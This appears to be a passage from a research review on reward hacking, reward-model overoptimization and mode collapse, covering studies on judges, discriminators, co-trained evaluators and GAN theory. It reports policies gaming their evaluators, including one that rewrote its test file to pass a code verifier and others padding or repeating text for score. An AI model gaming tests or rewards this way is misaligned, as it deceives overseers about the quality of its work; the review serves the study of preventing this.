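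To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons (M). For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%, too small a difference to separate them. For larger proxies, √log M fitted better. Growth proportional to M or √M fitted far worse in every test. More data helps little either way, since √log M rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The experiments used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, and didn't train a policy.

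In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies using language models as judges of short stories. Their gold judge had 32 billion parameters, and smaller judges were trained to reproduce its verdicts. Some of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, while others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating.

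In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy's gold Elo rating, which is computed from wins and losses in pairwise comparisons, rose to 803 and then fell to 501. A policy trained with the same judge model before the judge had learned any verdicts finished higher, at 542.

The advantage of verdict-only judges may not extend beyond this set-up, because the gold judge also gave only verdicts and the two kinds of judge were trained differently. When Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the verdict-only policy's story in 42, which is close to chance. The study also found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set poorly predicts its success in training. This result is easier to believe because it fits the theory and also appeared within one training run, where a reasoning judge saved at 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later version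 at 82.3%.

Two other findings complicate the 2022 results. With reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked after about 130 steps, the next largest after about 320, and the two smallest near the end of training. Gao and colleagues saw no such effect of policy size, and their larger policy had a lower KL divergence from its starting point after the same number of steps. Weakening DPO's version of the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from under 400 to over 1,100. Evidently, a penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization can also prevent most of the improvement, at least in short runs.

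### Image rewards and a small judge

In image generation, the pictures with the highest reward have not always been the ones people prefer. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of training an image model on ImageReward, a model of human preferences. The method with the highest ImageReward score, 1.29, came fourth when people ranked the pictures, and its images often had excessive detail and high-frequency noise. The researchers' own method came first in the human ranking, with an ImageReward score of 0.85.

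Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the kind of reward matters. They trained the image model Janus-Pro in four separate runs:

- with HPS, which predicts human preferences
- with GDino, an object detector that checks for the things named in the prompt
- with ORM, a language model that judges whether image and prompt match
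- with HPS and GDino together

Each run mostly improved the scores related to its own reward. HPS led to garish, oversaturated colours, and GDino and ORM led to plain scenes built around single objects. Images from all four runs contained structural artifacts, such as duplicated limbs, warped tennis rackets and a human body with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one clean picture and one with artifacts, and checked which picture scored higher:

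| Reward | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 |

HPS did little better than chance, and GDino and ORM usually gave both pictures the same score. A reward that can't detect artifacts doesn't train the model to avoid them. To address this, the researchers introduced ArtifactReward, a vision-language model with a prompt tuned on about 200 labelled images. Adding it to HPS raised realism on the WISE benchmark from 0.45 to 0.58, but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55.

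These results are clearer evidence of a shared blind spot than of overoptimization. On WISE, all four runs without ArtifactReward still beat the untrained model on realism, aesthetics and consistency with the prompt. It is also unclear how many of the artifacts the training created and how many it failed to remove.

The harm is much clearer in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* by Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026). They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to predict the next line of everyday conversations. A second copy of the same model judged each prediction against the real line for similarity of meaning and completeness of information. The reward reached about 1.4 out of 2 for a policy that answered directly and about 1.8 for one that reasoned first.

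Human annotators then chose between the model's line and the real one in 100 conversations. The original model won 36.5% of these comparisons, and neither judge-trained policy won any. The probability the policies assigned to the real lines also fell, most for the policy that reasoned. This drop alone would be weaker evidence, because a policy that settles on one good reply also assigns less probability to other good ones.

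The policies had learned to write very long replies, repeat recent lines word for word, reaffirm details that nobody had questioned, and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks, but others took their place. Gandhi and colleagues report that all the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model that was too expensive to use as the judge in training. Before training, the small judge's scores on ordinary replies had correlated fairly well with Claude's, at above 0.5, but this agreement didn't extend to the replies that training produced.

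### Penalties written during training

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas et al., 2026) studied overoptimization in a larger, 35-billion-parameter policy on two tasks. In one, the policy wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model had learned from clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, the policy wrote short stories, and the reward model had learned from people's preferences between stories. Two outside benchmarks measured quality. MindEval rates simulated counselling sessions from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench rates stories from 0 to 100.

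When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, the reward rose throughout the 200 steps in both tasks, while the benchmark scores rose and then fell. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay", up from almost none at the start, and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A single "Okay" is harmless, and the reward model scored each reply separately, so it could not penalize the repetition across replies to different patients. Repetition also spread to the policy's private reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named the online forum where the story prompts came from grew from 1% to 59%.

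The researchers' remedy, Dynalize, leaves the reward model frozen and adds penalties while the policy trains:

1. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses, marked to show which ones the reward model favoured.
2. It looks for a bad habit among the favoured responses and describes it in a sentence or two. At most one new penalty joins the active list each time.
3. A smaller language model checks every new response against the list.
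4. Each penalty that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward.
5. A penalty leaves the list once none of the sampled responses trigger it.

In the counselling task, Dynalize produced 20 penalties, including ones for asking several questions at once, explaining psychology that the patient hadn't asked about, and opening with filler such as "Okay, so". The benchmark results were:

| Task | Training reward | Best score | Score at step 200 |
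|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling | Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling | With Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories | Reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories | With Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Dynalize improved both the best and the final score, so it did more than stop training at the right moment. Both final scores are still slightly below the best, so it didn't remove the decline entirely. The method can act only after a habit has appeared in the policy's responses.

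The language model that graded both benchmarks also wrote the penalties, which could favour Dynalize. For counselling, Baldo and colleagues had two other models grade the same conversations, and both sets of grades showed the same decline without penalties and a similar or larger advantage with them. They didn't do this check for stories, and people didn't rate the results of either task.

They also tested a version of the counselling task with up to four replies per conversation, in which the reward model received the earlier replies when scoring each new one. It could in principle have penalized repetition, but the benchmark score still rose and then fell.

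Finally, they tried to repair the reward model. They added about 15,000 pairs to its original 30,000. Each new pair contrasted a high-scoring response that triggered no penalty with one that showed a known bad habit. They trained a new reward model on the larger set, froze it and restarted policy training. The new model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.6%, compared with 78.5% for the original. The policy's benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, and most of the bad habits it exploited were new.

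## Updating the evaluator while the model trains

Baldo and colleagues froze their reward model again after retraining it, whereas a GAN's discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest samples. Several research groups have tried continually updating reward models in this way for text, images, video and music. The main obstacle is the supply of labels, because people can't compare new outputs at every training step. A co-trained evaluator therefore needs another source of good examples, such as real data, a stronger model's outputs or answers that pass a rule-based check.

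### A language model trained against a discriminator

The method most like a GAN is generative adversarial distillation (GAD), from Microsoft Research's *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", in this case OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. Outsiders can read GPT-5-Chat's answers but can't see the probabilities it assigns to words, so the usual approach is to fine-tune the student on the answers. In GAD, the student writes its own answers and a discriminator compares them with the teacher's.

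The student is the generator. The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added output layer that gives each answer a single score, D. For a prompt x, let y be the teacher's answer and G(x) the student's. The two networks play over

V(G, D) = E[−log σ(D(y) − D(G(x)))], with σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t))

The discriminator lowers V by scoring the teacher's answer above the student's, and the student raises V by closing the gap. V is the Bradley–Terry loss from reward modelling, with the teacher's answer always treated as the preferred one. For the discriminator, it is also the paired loss used in R3GAN, except that here both items in a pair respond to the same prompt.

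As in RLHF, the student treats D(G(x)) as a reward. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples eight answers to each prompt and gives each one an advantage:

A = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely. Adding a constant to all eight scores or multiplying them by a positive number does not change the advantages, because of the subtraction and division. The discriminator still scores each answer separately, so the model's best strategy against a fixed discriminator is as narrow as the generator's in an image GAN.

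Training took about 2,400 steps. The first third was a warm-up, in which the student learned to imitate the teacher's answers by ordinary fine-tuning while the discriminator learned to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. The remaining 1,600 or so steps were adversarial, with both networks updated on every batch.

To test whether the updates mattered, Chi and colleagues trained another student against a frozen discriminator. They gave this student the same warm-up, then held it fixed while they trained a discriminator on its answers for two passes through the data. Then they froze the discriminator and resumed training the student. After about 300 steps, the student had begun to exploit the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), while the teacher's answers to similar prompts averaged 329. This failure did not appear at any point in training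 when the discriminator was updated alongside the student.

The frozen discriminator had enough training, but it probably lacked examples of very long answers, because the student began writing them only after the discriminator had stopped learning. A co-trained discriminator trains on such answers as soon as they appear, so it can learn that the teacher doesn't write them.

Co-training didn't hold length steady, though. In each experiment, Chi and colleagues reported the saved version of the student with the highest quality score among those whose answers had an acceptable length. This selection can't explain the difference between the two training runs, but it makes the reported students weak evidence about length. Even with this selection, the average answer from the largest student, which has 14 billion parameters, grew from 322 tokens to 439, a third longer than the teacher's, and an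 optimal discriminator would have penalised that difference.

To measure quality, GPT-4o scored each answer against one it had written itself, with 50 meaning a tie. The largest student scored 50.0 before distillation, 50.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. Since the GAD student outscored the teacher it was trained to imitate, it probably gained something other than resemblance, and GPT-4o may have given longer answers higher scores. But human annotators also favoured GAD. In almost all comparisons with the untrained and fine-tuned students, they preferred the GAD student's answer more than half the time and the other answer less than 30% of the time.

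Chi and colleagues also ran a toy experiment that clearly shows mode dropping. The teacher generates numbers from 0 to 9 from a distribution with several peaks. The student is a single Gaussian, so it can't match them all. Fine-tuning on the teacher's samples spread the student's probability over all ten numbers, while GAD concentrated it on peaks the student could reach. Chi and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a small model may do better to imitate part of a teacher's behaviour well than all of it badly, but in an image GAN it would count as a failure. Their main experiments graded answers one by one, so they can't show whether the distilled students also lost variety.

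### Where the good examples come from

GAD's discriminator learns what GPT-5-Chat's answers look like, so the standard it sets is only as good as those answers. For mathematics, a rule can provide a more reliable standard.

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan et al., 2025) starts from Math-Verify, a program that extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with the known answer. On the paper's test set, 96% of the responses Math-Verify accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of all correct responses because it failed to extract answers in unusual formats. A reward model that takes the question, the known answer and the response as input handles varied formats better, but a policy can learn to exploit it.

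Their method, Cooper, uses the reward model to train the policy and the program to train the reward model. At each step it does the following:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each question, and the reward model scores them.
2. Cooper picks one response that the program accepts as correct.
3. An assistant language model rewrites that response so that it ends in a wrong answer, and the program confirms that the answer is wrong.
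4. The reward model learns to score the correct version higher.

The table gives average accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | Program as reward | Frozen reward model | Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 54.9 | 57.5 | 38.9 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 38.5 | 42.2 | 24.8 | 42.7 |

Training against the frozen reward model left both policies much worse than before training. The Qwen policy may have ended up even worse than the table's average of 38.9 suggests, because the five scores printed for that run average 29.2. Around step 120, the reward in the frozen run jumped to nearly 1 as accuracy on test problems collapsed. With Cooper, the reward stayed near 0.5.

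The reason Cooper worked is less clear. The wrong answers in its training pairs are rewrites of correct solutions, so the reward model never learns directly from whatever trick the policy has found. Perhaps a solution and its rewrite differ in little except the result, which teaches the reward model to check the final answer and ignore the rest. Hong and colleagues found that the reward model's accuracy on a fixed test stayed near 89.7% throughout, so the updates did no serious damage, but this doesn't show that they removed the flaws the policy would have exploited. The program alone did almost as well as Cooper, so Cooper's main benefit was making a learned reward safe to use where a rule was already available.

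No such rule exists for images. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead used eight reference images for each prompt. Another image generator, Qwen-Image, produced them, so the method is also partly distillation. They trained Stable Diffusion 3 using PickScore, a reward model that predicts which of two images people would prefer. They updated PickScore only when Stable Diffusion 3's images outscored the reference images on average, which they took as a sign of reward hacking. The update trained PickScore's last two image-processing layers to tell the two sets apart.

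Training with a frozen PickScore and with an updated one led to almost the same final PickScore, 22.82 and 22.78, compared with 21.70 before training. But evaluators preferred the image quality of the model trained with updates in 70% of comparisons, so part of the other model's score may have come from flaws in PickScore. Using a KL penalty as the safeguard instead led to a much smaller gain, with a final score of only 21.84.

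Updating PickScore didn't fully solve the problem. Mao and colleagues say that training on it still tended to lower image quality compared with the original Stable Diffusion 3. They had more success with a discriminator built on DINO, a general-purpose vision model. They kept DINO frozen and trained only a small layer on top to separate reference images from generated ones. Evaluators preferred the resulting images to the original model's on aesthetics in 72.4% of comparisons, and also rated them better on quality and fidelity to the prompt.

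In an experiment that rewarded legible text, Mao and colleagues used a fixed rule as the text reward and supplemented it with a measure of similarity to the reference images, instead of training it adversarially. The paper's 85.3% win rate for aesthetics in that experiment therefore isn't evidence for updating the evaluator during training.

### An updated reward that still collapses

Keeping the evaluator current isn't always enough. In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Wan2.1, a text-to-video model with 1.3 billion parameters. Their reward model scores Wan2.1's compressed representation of a video before it is decoded into pixels. This saves computation but gives the generator a short, smooth path to a higher score. With a frozen reward model and no other constraint, the reward approached its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos were blurry by update 15 and had collapsed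 by update 100.

Continuing to train the generator on real videos slowed the damage. Over 1,000 steps, the reward rose from 0.64 to 0.74, while the share of generated videos with noticeable movement fell from 68% to 28%. The generated videos also became more alike. In the reward model's features, the distance between neighbouring generated videos fell from 1.16 to 0.74 times the distance between neighbouring real videos.

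Su and colleagues then let the reward model keep learning. The share of videos with movement rose to 90%, then fell to 19% by step 750. With a higher learning rate, it rose to 84% and fell to 17% by step 450. The reward model was up to date in these runs, so stale scores can't be the whole explanation for the drop. Su and colleagues attribute it to the generator's objective, which set a fixed target score of 0.9. The reward model could barely separate real from generated videos and scored both at around 0.55, so the generator never reached the target, and the reward kept pushing it whether or not the videos could still improve.

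CoRe changes the target to the score of a real video for the same prompt. Once the generated video scores as high, the reward no longer affects the generator, which was the case in 44% of generator updates. A second term moves the generated video's features closer to those of the real one, and a third continues ordinary training on real data.

The reward model also trains on real videos, and takes ten update steps for every generator step. It learns to score good real videos above both generated videos and real videos labelled as low-quality. Without the low-quality real videos, it could learn to recognise real footage without learning what makes a video good.

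In the clearest test, Su and colleagues started from one saved generator and gave it 100 more updates with each objective. Noticeable movement appeared in 56.9% of videos with the fixed target and 69.4% with the relative target. The feature term added another 12 to 15 points. The claim that CoRe remains stable is less well supported, because the unanchored runs took several hundred generator updates to collapse and CoRe's run was much shorter. The paper's tables also list different values for some results, including CoRe's final score for movement, which is 86.7% in one table and at most 84.7% in another. CoRe also lowered the image quality score from 67.9 to 64.4.

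### Keeping the two networks in balance

A co-trained evaluator can also learn too fast. In GAD, skipping the student's warm-up lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.7. Chi and colleagues suggest that the discriminator could then recognise the student's answers too easily to give useful feedback. Skipping the discriminator's warm-up instead lowered the score to 49.0, slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary fine-tuning without a discriminator.

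A bigger discriminator didn't help either. When Chi and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator instead of a 3-billion-parameter one, the student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8. This is compatible with the finding that larger discriminators often increased variety in image GANs, because the GAD scores measure the quality of individual answers, not their variety.

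Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, control the balance directly. Their policy adds chords to a melody as someone plays it, without knowing which notes come next. Frozen reward models score how well the chords fit the melody. A policy trained on these rewards learned to repeat a few simple chords that fit almost anything.

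Wu and colleagues kept the frozen rewards and added a discriminator, which learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in three collections of pop and folk songs. It contributes −log(1 − D) to the reward, where D is its estimated probability that a sequence came from the collections. The discriminator doesn't receive the melody, so its output depends only on whether the chords resemble real progressions.

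For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator learned once every five updates. After that, it learned only when the average reward it gave over the last three policy updates exceeded 1, which corresponds to a D of about 0.63, so the policy had to fool it before it could improve. The discriminator learned only 67 times over 1,000 policy updates, so an evaluator can be useful even if it stays fixed most of the time.

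In the table, harmony is the share of the melody that belongs to the chord playing at that moment. Diversity is a Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct chord sequences.

| Chords from | Harmony | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.368 | 29.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 |
| Reinforcement learning with the discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 |
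| The original songs | 0.727 | 27.9 |

The discriminator restored most of the lost variety without reducing harmony. The gain in diversity held across three random seeds and was larger with GRPO, where diversity rose from 16.9 to 26.6. Twelve experienced musicians who played with the system rated it above an earlier one, ReaLchords, on how fast it adapted and how much control they felt they had. ReaLchords had less training data and no bonus for varied output, so the discriminator may not be the only reason for the higher ratings.

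The discriminator couldn't replace handwritten rules. Wu and colleagues also penalised long silences, early endings, repeated chords and sequences that broke the required format. When they removed these penalties, the policy produced invalid sequences that exploited the remaining rewards. Real songs never contain such sequences, so a discriminator should easily reject them. Perhaps it was updated too rarely to learn this, or the frozen rewards outweighed its low scores. Giving it more weight doesn't look promising, since doubling its weight with all the rules in place lowered harmony to 0.456 and left diversity about the same.

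### Remembering the student's old mistakes

GAD's discriminator learns only from the student's latest answers. Suppose the student used to invent facts but starts refusing to answer after an update. The discriminator then trains on refusals, and little in its training data keeps its scores for invented facts low, so the student may start inventing facts again. Thanh-Tung and Tran described the same forgetting in the discriminators of image GANs.

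*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, Meta AI, 2026) addresses this problem with a pool of 4,096 recent comparisons. Each contains a prompt, the teacher's answer and an answer from an earlier version of the student. Once the pool is full, it supplies half of every discriminator batch. The old comparisons replace new ones, so the discriminator does no extra training. The student still learns only from its latest answers.

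To show what the pool changes, Ma and colleagues work out the optimal score. For a given prompt, let τ(y) be the teacher's probability of giving answer y, and q(y) the probability of y among the student answers in the discriminator's training data. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when

r(y) = log(τ(y) / q(y)) + c

where c is the same for every answer to that prompt. The reasoning takes two answers, i and j, at a time. The discriminator meets i from the teacher against j from the student with probability τ(i)q(j), and the reverse with probability τ(j)q(i). The best score gap between i and j is the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, and the formula gives that gap for every pair at once. The theorem assumes finitely many answers, all with some probability under both τ and q, and a discriminator that can represent any scores.

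An ordinary GAN's optimal discriminator contains the same information, since the log-odds of p_data/(p_data + p_G) are log(p_data/p_G). The formula also explains GAD's toy experiment. If q is the student's own distribution, the average score of the student's answers is −KL(student‖teacher) plus a constant. Raising that average slightly, with the discriminator held at its optimum, therefore lowers KL(student‖teacher). A limited student minimizes this divergence by concentrating on the peaks it can reach, as the single Gaussian fitted to two clusters does.

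Ma and colleagues illustrate the pool with two kinds of answer, A and B. The teacher gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the current student does the opposite. Without a pool, the gap between the scores of A and B is

log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = 2.77

Suppose that earlier students in the pool gave A and B equally often. With half of each batch from the pool, the discriminator's training data contain A with probability 0.35 and B with probability 0.65. The gap shrinks to

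log(0.8/0.35) − log(0.2/0.65) = 2.01

A still scores higher, but the discriminator reacts less strongly to the student's latest shift.

The smaller gap in this example wouldn't change the student's training, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores, which cancels out the size of the gap when there are only two possible scores. Ma and colleagues note that the pool matters when it changes the order of the scores or their relative spacing, and relative spacing can change only if there are at least three kinds of answer.

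Old answers can also bias the reward. If the student reached the teacher's 0.8/0.2 split while the pool still held equal amounts of A and B, A would score 0.77 higher than B when the two should score the same, and the student would overshoot. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate overall if it reduces random error by more than the bias it adds. They assume this condition holds but don't measure it.

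The bias should be small in practice because the pool covers only about the last 16 steps. But Thanh-Tung and Tran's discriminator accepted fakes from 500 updates earlier, which a pool of this size wouldn't have contained.

Ma and colleagues tested the method with two students, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using the GPT-5-Chat answers that the GAD researchers had released. Three language models judged the results on four sets of prompts. The table shows the average gain over GAD in percentage points:

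| Judge | Qwen student | Llama student |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.9 | 2.0 |

These gains are small but not trivial compared with those from GAD itself. By the first judge's scores, GAD improved the Qwen student by only 0.6 points over the undistilled model. The pool did better in all 24 combinations of student, judge and prompt set. These combinations share prompts and reference answers, so Ma and colleagues rightly don't treat them as 24 independent tests.

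There is less evidence that the pool steadied the discriminator. In one run of 748 adversarial updates, Ma and colleagues measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a new answer from the student. With ordinary GAD, this accuracy dipped below 50% six times and fell as low as 41.4%. With the pool, it dipped below 50% once, to 46.1%. Average accuracy was about 90% with either method, so neither student came close to fooling the discriminator as often as a GAN's generator would at equilibrium.

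These dips could mean that the discriminator had forgotten earlier answers, but the student may also have changed faster than the discriminator could adapt. Having the discriminator rescore answers from much earlier students would test for forgetting directly, much as Liang and colleagues did with digits. Until someone does this, forgetting is a plausible explanation for the gains, but its effect has not been measured.

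### Discriminators and verifiers together

A discriminator can reward a student for sounding like the teacher while getting the answer wrong. A verifier, such as a set of software tests, has the opposite weakness, because it accepts any output that passes, however strange. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, multiply the two:

Reward = (1 if the output passes, otherwise 0) × D

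Here D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration rather than the policy's own. An output that fails the verifier gets no reward, whatever its style, so the discriminator needs to train only on outputs that pass. This filtering also makes its task more useful, because with failed outputs included it could succeed largely by detecting errors, which the verifier already does.

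The method raised bug-fixing accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as those in the demonstrations, which were programmers' own repairs. A policy trained on the tests alone also produced correct programs, but it tended to rewrite the code from scratch. Training with a discriminator and no verifier kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy.

The experiment with a flawed verifier is closer to reward hacking. In Countdown-Code, a model must combine several numbers to reach a target and return a solution file and a test file. The verifier runs the returned test file, so the model can pass by rewriting the test. Another language model, o4-mini, wrote the demonstrations and cheated this way in 10% of them.

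When Damani and colleagues used only the verifier, the policy soon stopped doing the arithmetic and cheated. The cheating rate stayed above 96% at every KL penalty strength they tried. With the discriminator, cheating rose around step 30 and then fell to about 1% by the end, while true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign that an answer came from the policy.

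The formula for an optimal discriminator partly supports this. If half of the policy's passing outputs cheated and 10% of the demonstrations did, a cheating output would score 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 0.17, and an honest one 0.64. But if only 1% of the policy's outputs cheated, a cheating output would score 0.91 and an honest one 0.48, so an optimal discriminator would push cheating up towards 10%. The policy cheated less often than its demonstrations did, so something else must have helped, perhaps a discriminator that reacted slowly once cheating had become rare.

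For short stories, the demonstrations were popular human-written stories from Reddit. The "verifier" was itself a frozen learned evaluator, a language model that decided whether the policy's story was better than a human one. Training with the discriminator raised the policy's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%, according to a different, stronger judge. Training on the frozen judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories.

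The discriminator kept the mix of tones much closer to the human mix, although it scored each story separately. When the policy writes too many ominous stories, an ominous story is more likely to have come from the policy, so the discriminator learns to give it a lower score, which a frozen judge can't do.

The discriminator could also learn the wrong differences. When it processed whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories swung widely during training. Damani and colleagues therefore gave it short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by another language model. Training became steadier and the policy earned more reward from the judge. Damani and colleagues say that careful engineering reduced the instability of adversarial training but didn't eliminate it.

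## Where the resemblance holds and where it fails

A discriminator can do the job of a reward model, and a language model can exploit its errors once it stops learning. It is tempting to conclude that mode collapse and reward-model overoptimization are one failure. The argument would run:

1. Against a fixed evaluator, a model's expected score is an average over its outputs.
2. The best response therefore puts all the probability on the top-scoring outputs.
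3. A learned evaluator is unreliable on outputs unlike its training data.
4. Training therefore concentrates the model on outputs that the evaluator overrates.

Exploitation of an evaluator's errors explains overoptimization well but mode collapse less well, because a model can lose variety even when its evaluator makes no errors. A more accurate evaluator may therefore cure overoptimization without curing mode collapse.

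### The formal links

Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning also train two networks together. One network chooses actions, and the other learns to predict how much reward each action will bring. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) describes a GAN as a special case. The acting network sets every pixel of an image. The environment then picks at random between that image and a real one, and gives a reward of 1 for a real image and 0 for a generated one. The predicted reward is the probability that the image is real, which is what a discriminator outputs.

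The generator can't affect this reward, because the environment picks at random, so every generator earns 0.5 on average. But some features are more common in real images than in generated ones, so they correlate with reward and the discriminator scores them highly. Once the generator adopts these features, they stop predicting reward. An RLHF policy can affect its true reward, because it can write responses that people prefer. Overoptimization requires true quality to fall, which can't happen in this version of a GAN because the average true reward is fixed.

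Pfau and Vinyals also point out that when the acting network can observe the full state of its environment, the optimal policy is deterministic. A GAN generator, by contrast, has to stay random to match its data. Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore does not reward a model for keeping its outputs varied.

Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, proved an exact equivalence with one kind of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. It applies only if one can compute the generator's probability q(x) for each output, as one can for a language model but not for an ordinary image GAN. The discriminator then takes the form

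D(x) = p̂(x) / (p̂(x) + q(x)), with p̂(x) = exp(r(x)) / Z

The network learns the reward r and the constant Z, and takes q from the generator. Finn and colleagues add together the two usual forms of the generator's loss, and the sum simplifies to

−E[r(x)] − H(q) + log Z

Here H is entropy, which is higher when the generator spreads its probability more widely. The generator therefore maximises reward plus entropy.

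The entropy term determines whether the generator's output stays varied. If 60% of the data are A and 40% are B, a perfect evaluator's reward r is the logarithm of the data's probability plus a constant, so A scores 0.41 higher than B. A generator that maximises this reward alone produces only A. With the same reward and the entropy term at full weight, it produces the correct 60/40 split, even if the reward then stays fixed. At a tenth of that weight, it produces A 98% of the time.

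Imitation learning combines the two fields in practice. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), a policy learns to copy an expert by reinforcement learning, and a discriminator that compares the policy's actions with the expert's supplies the training signal. With an optimal discriminator, the policy minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the expert's behaviour. The objective can also include an entropy bonus, which Ho and Ermon used on only one of nine tasks. On a simulated humanoid, the method matched the expert with every amount of data tested, while supervised copying never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance.

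Ho and Ermon call the discriminator in generative adversarial imitation learning "a local cost function", meaning that it guides the next step from the current policy. Finn and colleagues add that nobody can recover the expert's cost function from this kind of discriminator, so users discard it after training. A reward model is supposed to remain useful for longer.

### Relative and absolute scores

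An optimal discriminator's score depends on the current generator, as in the ratio Ma and colleagues derived. A flawless picture of a lizard therefore scores highly while the generator rarely draws lizards, and lower once it draws too many. Developers intend a reward model, by contrast, to give a response the same score whether the policy writes it once or every time. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the overall level of the scores, but the differences between responses' scores still shouldn't depend on the policy.

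Freezing therefore affects the two evaluators differently. A correct discriminator becomes wrong as soon as the generator's proportions change, even if every sample still looks like the data. A reward model's correct scores stay correct as the policy changes, but errors arise when the policy produces responses that the model was never trained to score. Retraining a discriminator on current samples corrects the outdated proportions, whereas the reward model needs information that was missing from its training data.

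The resemblance is closest when a frozen discriminator scores unfamiliar outputs. In the GAD experiments, a student trained against a frozen discriminator produced overlong answers, which is overoptimization in the ordinary sense. Updating the discriminator prevented that failure, but in a toy test the student still settled on a few modes, so fixing the evaluator's errors does not by itself preserve variety.

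### Realistic samples and bad responses

A collapsed generator can produce excellent samples. On the ring of eight clusters, the GAN that covered only one mode produced slightly more high-quality samples than the real data contained. The policies that Gandhi and colleagues trained against a small judge failed differently, because people never preferred their replies to the real ones.

Reading single responses can therefore expose reward hacking, but only a comparison of many responses can expose a loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) describes language model runs in which the reward improves, each output scores well, and no measure of single outputs detects the collapse. The two problems can also occur together. When Baldo and colleagues trained a policy to write stories, its quality fell and nearly every story contained the word "galactic".

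A GAN can use real data to correct its discriminator at every training step without new judgements, whereas correcting a reward model usually requires them. But real data only train the discriminator to judge how closely an output resembles that data. The discriminator therefore can't identify a response that is better than anything in the data, which is often what developers want reinforcement learning to produce.

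RLHF has a safeguard that most GANs lack, a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference model that already writes well. A GAN's generator usually starts from random weights, so its starting point isn't worth preserving. Ho and Ermon limit how far each update can move their policy, but over many updates it can still move any distance from where it started.

### Two hard cases

A model can lose variety even if its reward model scores every response correctly. In an example from Li, Zhang and colleagues, a user asks for one online shop to try first for a leather wallet, and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replies "Amazon" four times out of four. If Amazon is slightly the best suggestion, a policy that maximises a perfect reward should always name it. Its responses are no worse, but they lack variety because variety was not part of the reward. If several shops are equally good, always naming one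 of them earns the same reward as naming a mixture, so maximising the reward doesn't preserve variety in that case either.

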